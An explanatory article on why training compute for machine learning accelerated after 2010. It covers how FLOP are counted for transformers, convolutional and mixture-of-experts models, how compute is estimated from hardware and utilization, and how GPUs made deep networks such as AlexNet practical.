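# Why deep neural networks drove rapid growth in machine learning's demand for compute since 2010

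## What training compute is and how slowly it grew before 2010

In machine learning, programmers give a computer examples of a task and a procedure for fitting a model to them, instead of writing out rules for the task. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic the fitting takes. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated that the training compute of leading systems doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. Over ten years, compute grows 64-fold at the older pace (six doublings) and about a million-fold at the newer one (twenty doublings). Deep neural networks, which are models with many successive layers, spread through the field at about the time the pace changed.

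### Models, parameters and FLOP

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose an estate agent predicts the price of a flat with the formula price = a × floor area + b. The parameters are a and b. Training is the search for values of a and b that fit a list of past sales. The agent can then use the trained model to predict the price of another flat from its floor area, which is called inference.

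A neural network is a model with far more parameters, made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The units form layers. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness of the pixels, each later layer takes in the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. They take up about 700 gigabytes of disc space, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), and would fit on a large laptop drive.

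Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) defines a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Adding 3.20 to 1.15 is one FLOP. Pricing a flat with the estate agent's formula takes two, a multiplication and an addition. *Estimation*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's large database of models, follows the same rule but also counts whole-number operations for older systems that used them.

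FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. It measures a chip's speed, while FLOP measures an amount of work, much as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. According to Our World in Data, one high-end graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 3090, would complete 1.1 million petaFLOP if it ran at full capacity for a year. A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP, so that is 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives a speed of about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 35 trillion operations a second.

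### The final training run

Developers rarely train a model only once. They try different numbers of layers and different settings, discard most of the attempts, and then carry out a final run that produces the model they publish or sell. Sevilla and colleagues count only this final run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same research, explains that researchers generally do not report the others. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis with a 2019 addendum, argues for looking at one model at a time because the compute used to train a single model is more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre to track how powerful the best models are.

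The rule leaves out most of what companies now spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an estimate for OpenAI with stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI (about $500 million of $5 billion in 2024), 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending. The rule also leaves out inference, the work of answering users once a model is in service.

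The omission matters less for the growth rate than these percentages suggest. If final runs had always made up a tenth of the total, the total would have grown as fast as the final runs did. If their share has fallen, the published trend understates the growth in demand. The three companies' figures cover only 2024 and 2025, so they don't show whether the share was constant or fell.

### Growth per year and doubling time

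Some sources give growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. For growth of 1.5 times a year, ln 1.5 is 0.405, so the doubling time is 8.32 divided by 0.405, or about 20.5 months. The other rows below use the same steps for growth of 4 and 5 times a year.

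| Growth per year (g) | ln g | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.405 | 20.5 months | about 58 times |
| 4 times | 1.386 | 6.0 months | about 1 million times |
| 5 times | 1.609 | 5.2 months | about 10 million times |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive language models since 2020 has grown by a factor of 5 a year and doubled every 5.2 months, two figures that agree under the formula. The last column shows how much small differences in doubling time matter over a decade. Shortening the doubling time from 6.0 months to 5.2 makes the total growth nine times larger.

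### Moore's law and the trend before 2010

Moore's law is an observation about how many components manufacturers can put on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Below that number, the chip's fixed cost is spread over too few components, and above it, too many chips are faulty. The number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, the version people usually mean today.

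For a long time, computers' speed grew at a similar pace to their number of components, though more components do not automatically make a computer faster. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) reports that the performance of general-purpose processors doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every two years from 2003 to 2010. A research group that bought a new computer at the same price every few years and ran it for the same number of days would therefore have doubled its training compute every 18 to 24 months without spending more.

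The historical record looks much like that. The dataset of Sevilla and colleagues includes 19 systems from before 2010, published between 1952 and 2009. The trend line through them rises from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP to about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a factor of nearly seven billion. Training compute along this line doubled every 21.3 months, which means it grew by a factor of 1.48 per year. The graphics card described above could do 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in about six seconds.

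The trend line is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, and they vary widely around it. Epoch AI has since collected figures for two neural networks from 1960 whose training compute differs by a factor of about 100,000. ADALINE used 6,600 FLOP, and a version of the perceptron used 720 million. The table lists a few other systems from the same data, with the time one RTX 3090 running at full speed would need to train each.

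| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one modern graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network | 1957 | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 20 billionths of a second |
| NetTalk, which turned written English into speech sounds | 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | under a thousandth of a second |
| LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | under a tenth of a second |
| A deep belief network trained on graphics chips | 2009 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | about half a minute |

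To estimate the uncertainty, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the line 1,000 times to random resamples of the systems, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 17 to 29 months, which corresponds to compute growing by a factor of 1.63 down to 1.33 a year. This interval is consistent with budgets that rose slowly, or even shrank, as hardware improved, but it excludes a doubling time of six months.

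Other selections of the data give similar doubling times. Extending the period to 2011 adds seven systems and gives 19.6 months. Keeping only the ten systems that set a new record for compute gives 19.9 months. In its addendum, OpenAI estimated about two years for 1959 to 2012 and warned that its older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Even an error that large has a limited effect over so long a period. If the 1952 end of the trend line were off by a factor of ten, the doubling time would change from 21 months to about 19 or 24.

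Although training compute grew about as fast as hardware improved, hardware may not have been the only cause. OpenAI tentatively attributes the slow early growth to both the limits of computers at the time and how much researchers were willing to spend. It also found that the field's booms and busts in funding had little effect on the compute used by individual systems, which is consistent with most groups using whatever machine they had.

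### The leading methods of the 2000s

Most of the successful machine learning of the 2000s did not use neural networks. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples, such as wanted and unwanted email, by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and practitioners often combined hundreds of small trees into one stronger predictor. Language software counted word sequences. To guess the word after "a cup of", it looked up how often each candidate had followed those words in a large collection of text. In computer vision, engineers designed features by hand, such as a summary of the directions of edges in each patch of an image, and used machine learning only to weigh them. Dean notes that systems with hand-engineered features still won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs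 into 1,000 categories, in both 2010 and 2011. The winners' five best guesses missed the correct label more than a quarter of the time.

Dean traces many of the key ideas and algorithms behind neural networks to the 1960s through the 1990s. He describes a surge of excitement around 1990, when researchers saw that a network could learn its own features from raw data. But the computers of the day could handle only very small problems this way, and most of the field moved on to other methods. Dean, who designed computing systems at Google, attributes this shift to the limits of hardware.

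The slow trend before 2010 seems to reflect mainly the neural networks that a minority kept building after they had fallen out of favour, and much less the methods that most practitioners used. In Epoch AI's list, most of the compute figures before 2010 belong to neural networks, while the entries for the original support vector machine, for gradient boosting (a way of combining trees) and for the best-known hand-designed image features have none. The 19 systems in the 2022 paper came from an earlier version of this list, so the balance there may differ a little. The change of pace around 2010 therefore cannot be only a result of neural networks replacing methods that needed less compute in the data, because the compute used by neural networks themselves had been growing slowly before it sped up.

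Two language models from 2007, added to the list later, do not fit this slow trend. Both worked by counting word sequences, and Epoch AI estimates that they ran on 400 and 1,500 processors. The larger one took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 7,000 times the level the 2022 trend line reaches at the end of 2009 and three times the figure for AlexNet, the deep network that won ImageNet in 2012. An organisation with enough machines could thus carry out a very large training run using an older method, well before deep networks took over. The 21-month trend reflects how much compute researchers typically used, which was far below what was possible in at least these two cases.

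## How the arithmetic of training a neural network adds up

Developers often do not report how much compute a training run took. But anyone who knows a neural network's size and how much data it processed can usually work out the total, because training repeats the same few steps of arithmetic a very large number of times.

### One layer, forwards and backwards

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input. Such a layer with 4,096 inputs and 128 units has one parameter, called a weight, for each pair of an input and a unit, or 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights. Each weight requires two FLOP, one to multiply it by its input and one to add the product to the unit's total, so the layer requires about 1.05 million FLOP. The units also add a constant and apply their fixed rule, but this takes only a few hundred operations, so estimates ignore it. Running an example through all the layers,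 from first to last, is called the forward pass.

The program then compares the network's prediction with the right answer and computes the loss, a measure of the error. To improve the network, the program computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It works out the gradients layer by layer, from the last to the first, in the backward pass. When it reaches the example layer, it has already computed how the loss responds to each of the layer's 128 results, and it has two calculations left to do.

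One calculation gives the gradients of the weights. Suppose a weight multiplies an input of 3, and the loss rises by 0.2 for every increase of 1 in the unit's result. Raising the weight by 0.01 raises the result by 0.03 and the loss by 0.006, so the weight's gradient is 0.6, which is 3 × 0.2. For each training example, the program does this multiplication for every weight and adds the product to that weight's running total, which takes two FLOP per weight.

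The other calculation gives the gradients of the layer's inputs, which the program uses to continue the backward pass through the layer before. Each input affects all 128 units, so the program multiplies each of the input's 128 weights by the gradient of the corresponding unit's result and adds up the products. This takes another two FLOP per weight. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOP per weight and the forward pass takes two, so for one training example the layer's 524,288 weights take 6 × 524,288, or about 3.1 million, FLOP.

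Finally, the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With Adam, a widely used method, this takes about 18 FLOP per weight by Epoch AI's count. But the program does it only once per batch, after adding up the gradients from many examples. GPT-3's smallest batches held 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the forward and backward passes took about 192,000 FLOP per weight for each 18-FLOP update.

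The ratio of operations in the backward pass to those in the forward pass can differ from 2 to 1. In the first layer, the two passes take the same number of operations, because the layer's inputs are raw data and need no gradients. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI checked this by running small networks with a profiler, a tool that counts a program's operations. In a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer, the ratio approached 1 to 1 as the batches grew. In a network with a single input and small batches, it came close to 3 to 1, because the weight updates were no longer negligible. For deep networks with large batches, they predict a ratio close to 2 to 1. The profiler miscounted some operations, so the measurements support the derivation only roughly.

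### From one layer to GPT-3

If a network uses each of its parameters once for every token, the cost of the whole training run follows directly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The last term counts tokens processed, so a text that the model goes through ten times counts ten times. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived this rule for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models today. For GPT-3, which processed 300 billion tokens in training, it gives:

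6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, makes the same calculation with the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and gets 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The RTX 3090 graphics card from the previous section would need about 285 years at full speed to do that many.

Some parameters require no arithmetic. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the computer looks these up. The first transformer, a translation model from 2017, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the lookup tables, which hold about 62 million parameters. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. In a model of GPT-3's size, the tables hold a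 tiny share of the parameters.

### Cost is a product

The rule multiplies two quantities that developers can increase separately: the size of the model and the amount of training data. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 1,400 times as much compute to train. A model ten times larger trained on ten times as much data takes a hundred times as much compute, and if both grow a thousandfold, compute grows a millionfold.

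If developers double both parameters and tokens once a year, compute quadruples every year, or doubles every six months. Compute could therefore grow at the pace seen since 2010 without either quantity doubling every six months. It can grow much less for the estate agent's formula, which has two parameters, than for a neural network, whose designer can keep adding layers and units. A pass through a million past sales takes at most 12 million FLOP, and adding more sales would soon stop changing the formula's fitted values.

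The same amount of compute can train very different models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the figures for two language models from DeepMind. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, which took 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which took 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test a prediction in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times the data, would make better use of the same compute.

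### Networks that reuse their weights

The rule fails for convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights called filters, and the computer applies every filter at many positions across the image. OpenAI counted the arithmetic in DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. The first layer has 3,072 weights, and applying them at 400 positions takes 1.23 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition, or two FLOP). A later, fully connected layer has 663,552 weights, over 200 times as many, but requires about half as much arithmetic because each weight is used only once per image.

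For such networks, analysts count the operations per image. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead of parameters, because a weight applied at 400 positions makes 400 connections. A forward pass then takes about two FLOP per connection in both kinds of layer.

AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds for a forward pass on one image. It went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

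0.75 billion × 2 FLOP × 3 (forward and backward) × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI lists the same inputs but gives a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷, probably because it rounded the number of multiply-adds. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, so multiplying parameters by images and by six would give only 3.9 × 10¹⁶, about a twelfth of the true figure. The five convolutional layers contain less than 5% of the parameters but account for more than 90% of the arithmetic. A designer can therefore greatly increase the compute needed to train an image network while hardly changing its number of parameters, for example by using larger images.

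### Networks that leave most of their weights idle

The parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model overstates how much arithmetic the model does per token. Many of its layers contain a large number of subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them to run for each token. The others do no arithmetic on that token.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model of this type from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 58 of its 61 layers, the model has one expert that runs for every token and 256 others, of which it runs eight. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active on any one token. It processed 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training stage, so the estimate is:

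6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high, because the arithmetic depends on the active parameters. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up.

T5, a 2019 language model from Google, uses only half of its parameters on each token, because one half of the network processes the input text and the other half produces the output. Brown and colleagues therefore count three FLOP per parameter per token for T5, compared with six for GPT-3.

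| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, largest version | 11 billion | 5.5 billion | 1 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

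DeepSeek-V3 uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but its training took ten times as much compute because it processed 49 times as many tokens.

### The extra cost of long inputs

The rule also leaves out part of what a transformer does. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with the tokens before it in the same input, to find out which of them matter for its meaning. This arithmetic involves no weights, and it grows with the length of the input. Kaplan and colleagues give the cost of a forward pass per token as:

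2 × parameters + 2 × layers × input length × width

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the second term divided by the first is the input length divided by 12 times the width. One model shape that Kaplan and colleagues discuss has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives about 1.5 billion parameters. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 1,024 / (12 × 1,600), or about 5%, to the number of operations. With inputs of 19,200 tokens, it would double the total, and with 128,000 tokens, it would take nearly seven times as many operations as everything else. Epoch AI's formula gives twice as many operations for attention, probably because it counts comparisons between each token and the whole input, while a model that uses only earlier tokens makes about half of those comparisons.

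Because the width is in the denominator, attention takes a smaller share of the compute in large models as long as the inputs stay short. Brown and colleagues left attention out of their estimates because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the compute in the models they analysed. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) notes that models with over 100 billion parameters spend the vast majority of their compute on large fully connected layers. A more efficient form of attention would therefore save almost no compute in these models.

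Developers limit this computation by training on short inputs for most of the run. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in inputs of about 4,000 tokens each, then briefly on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply that the training on longer inputs covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, yet it took 119,000 chip-hours. Each token took about five times as much chip time as in the main stage, though less efficient use of the chips may explain some of the difference.

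### Estimating from chips and time

Sometimes a developer describes its hardware but not its model. Analysts can then use a different formula:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that is never idle. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. It falls below 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and because few programs divide the work perfectly among a chip's many processors.

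AlexNet makes a good check because its developers published both kinds of detail. They trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards for five to six days. Each card has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed 33% utilization. With 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, the estimate is:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is within about 6% of OpenAI's count of operations, but the method is less precise than this match suggests. Assuming five or six days instead of 5.5 would lower or raise the result by 9%, and assuming 17% utilization (OpenAI's usual figure for ordinary processors) would halve it. At peak speed, the cards could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 5.5 days, so OpenAI's count implies that they ran at about 31% of that speed.

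OpenAI worked out several other systems both ways. The table multiplies out the inputs it lists.

| System | Task | Counting operations (FLOP) | Chips and time (FLOP) | Larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labelling photographs | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.02 |
| VGG | Labelling photographs | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.02 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 |
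| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |

For Seq2Seq, OpenAI counted 7.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, fewer than its listed inputs give, so one of those inputs is probably a misprint. Epoch AI also compared the two methods on a few models, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. These comparisons cover only systems whose developers published enough for both calculations. The errors can be much larger when the hardware has to be guessed.

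Utilization is usually the least reliable input. In Epoch AI's experiments with convolutional networks on single graphics cards, it ranged from 30% to 75%. Published figures for large language models include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI now treats 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. For their 2022 dataset, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%. If a run they assumed was at 10% achieved 30%, their estimate is a third of the true figure. Where a paper did not name its chips, they often guessed them from the year of publication.

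The number format can matter just as much, because a chip's peak speed is higher for numbers with fewer digits. DeepSeek trained V3 on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, calculates that an H100 can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, which would come to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at that speed. The count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ implies a utilization of 35%, well within the typical range. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and utilization measured against that peak was only about 17%. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and the 8-bit format, and assumed 35% utilization, would have overestimated the compute by a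 factor of two.

According to its guide, Epoch AI's database does not adjust for number format, so it counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. Some of the growth in recorded compute is therefore growth in less precise operations.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where possible, because this avoids guessing the utilization. But the count can omit operations that the chips perform. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the total rises from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token.

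### Grades of confidence

When a developer reveals neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models where it knows both, then uses them to find the compute that would produce the new model's scores. This only works if the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the others. Analysts also have to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

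Epoch AI gives each record one of three grades, and each grade represents a 90% confidence interval. The last column converts the error into time, assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

| Grade | True value probably within | Typical case | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | The developer reports the details, or only the utilization is missing | 10 months |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week in an unstated number format | 20 months |
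| Speculative | a factor of 31 | GPT-4, for which the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports | 30 months |

The interval for a Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of nearly a factor of 1,000. The grade reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade suggests. Errors in individual estimates matter less for a trend across hundreds of models, as long as the errors are independent. If every estimate were off by the same factor, for example because of the same error in utilization, the growth rate would not change. It also would not change if uncounted experiments made up a constant share of compute.

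In December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, meaning models that set a new state of the art, came into wide use or met a similar criterion. About half of them, including many of the newest leading models, had no compute estimate. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-3 and two billion times the estimate for AlexNet.

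## How graphics chips made deep networks practical

In 2012, three researchers trained AlexNet, a run of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The main chip on such a card, a graphics processing unit (GPU), computes the colours of many pixels at once. One card that researchers used in 2009 had 240 small processing cores, while a desktop computer's ordinary processor (CPU) had two or four faster ones. Chip makers had designed GPUs for graphics, but neural networks turned out to use very similar arithmetic.

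### Many multiplications at once

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two of them, a computer takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the products. In a network layer, the first matrix holds a batch of training examples, one per row, and the second holds the weights, one column per unit.

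The layer from the previous section has 4,096 inputs and 128 units. For a batch of 128 examples, the size AlexNet used, its output has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. Each entry is a sum of 4,096 products, so the layer needs about 67 million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with 240 cores can work on 240 or more at a time.

Other calculations have to go step by step. To find a bank balance after 30 years of changing interest rates, a program needs each year's balance before it can compute the next, so extra cores are useless. Most programs are a mixture, and a formula called Amdahl's law gives the most they can gain. If N equally fast cores can share a fraction p of the work, and one core must do the rest alone:

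speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

With 240 cores, a program runs 2 times as fast as on one core if half of its work can be done in parallel, 9.6 times as fast if 90% can, and 71 times as fast if 99% can. A GPU's speed-up over a CPU is smaller because each GPU core is slower than a CPU core.

A GPU also runs fastest when neighbouring cores read neighbouring numbers from memory, as they do in matrix multiplication. In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, so the program jumps around in memory in an order that is hard to predict. CPUs have special circuits for such programs, including caches of recently used data and units that predict which instruction comes next. Dean points out that neural networks don't need most of this machinery, so chip designers can use the space for arithmetic.

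Parts of training must still happen in sequence, because each layer needs the results of the layer before it, and each update starts from the weights that the last update produced. AlexNet's training took about 840,000 successive updates, one for each batch of 128 images. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, argued that sequential updates make training hard to spread over many ordinary computers that each work on different examples. A GPU avoids this problem by doing the arithmetic within each update in parallel.

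### Early experiments with GPUs

In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard set out to speed up handwriting recognition, where training could take three weeks. Several attempts to build special machines for machine learning had failed because the hardware was expensive, poorly documented and soon obsolete, whereas a high-end graphics card cost only $200 to $500. They rejected support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods because these access memory too often, and chose a neural network with two layers of weights. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Graphics cards could then run only drawing programs, so the team had to express every step of training as colouring pixels inside a triangle.

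The network trained 3.3 times as fast on an NVIDIA card as on a CPU when its middle layer had 1,000 units, but only 1.3 times as fast when it had 200. These figures overstate the GPU's advantage, because the CPU was running basic code. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the CPU about twice as fast, which left the GPU only 1.5 times as fast on the large network and slower on the small one. A card from another manufacturer, ATI, reached a speed-up of 7, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many errors.

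*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) extended the approach to convolutional networks and rearranged the calculation so that each layer became one large matrix multiplication. This made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU with a tuned library and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a GPU, so most of the gain came from the rearrangement rather than the GPU.

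In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a language similar to C, so researchers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Raina and colleagues used it for deep belief networks, which are trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data. Copying data to and from the GPU was the main bottleneck, so they kept all the parameters in its memory throughout training. They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running a well-tuned library.

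| Type of layer | Parameters | CPU time per million examples | GPU time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| Fully connected | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| Fully connected | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| Fully connected | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |
| Units connected to patches of the image | 28 million | 9 hours | 57 minutes | 9.4 |
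| Units connected to patches of the image | 54 million | 18 hours | 1.8 hours | 10.1 |

The GPU's advantage was greatest for the largest fully connected layers, partly because large matrices keep all its cores busy. The CPU also became less efficient. From the second row to the third, the number of parameters rose about ninefold and the GPU's time 7.5-fold, while the CPU's time rose 31-fold.

Raina and colleagues also reported that a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters would take around a day to train instead of several weeks. The deep belief networks they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. The larger network used the patch design, for which the measured speed-up was about tenfold, so the often-quoted 70-fold speed-up does not apply to it. A tenfold speed-up still made it practical to train a network that few groups would have waited weeks for.

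These experiments measured speed. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the extra speed led to better results. The team trained five fully connected networks on MNIST with plain backpropagation, described in the previous section, and none of the refinements that other groups had added over the years. Before every pass through the data, they rotated, stretched and distorted the 60,000 training images, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. The GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as a CPU.

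The best network had five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and 12.1 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods. A difference of four digits could easily be chance. More importantly, a simple, decades-old method matched these more complicated, specialised methods once it had enough compute. Training took 114.5 hours on the GPU, and would have taken about 190 days at a fortieth of the speed.

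### AlexNet

Handwritten digits are an easy test, and many researchers doubted that results on them would carry over to photographs. In 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained convolutional networks on GPUs and reported the best published results on two sets of object images as well as on digits (*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*). AlexNet applied the same approach to the photographs in the ImageNet contest.

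Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 contest. Its five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network of the standard design had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points. The compute figure usually quoted for AlexNet covers only one such network.

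The developers also tested whether the network needed all its layers, and found that removing any of the middle ones made its first guess wrong about two percentage points more often. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they used a technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed, so part of the improvement in accuracy required extra compute.

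According to Dean, AlexNet's team was the only one to use a neural network in the 2012 contest. A year later, the vast majority of entries were deep networks, and the winning error rate was 11.7%.

### Why backpropagation had to wait

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, though *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces earlier versions to 1963. Convolutional networks trained with backpropagation date from 1989. AlexNet combined these methods with faster chips, more labelled data and changes that made deep networks easier to train.

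Cireşan and colleagues estimate that CPU cores were at least 20 times slower in the late 1990s, when researchers first tried neural networks on MNIST, than in 2010. A training run that took 114.5 hours on a GPU in 2010 would have taken about ten years on one of those older cores. Some groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s, but Hooker reports that these efforts were short-lived because custom chips were expensive to improve and had no consumer market to fund them. People who bought GPUs for games paid for each new generation of GPUs.

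Large labelled datasets also arrived late. ImageNet, released in 2009, gave AlexNet 20 times as many training images as MNIST has. Even with that much data, AlexNet overfitted without dropout, meaning it did much better on its training images than on new ones. Cireşan and colleagues worked around the shortage by distorting MNIST's 60,000 digit images to make more training examples, but distortion could not produce the photographs needed to train a network to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

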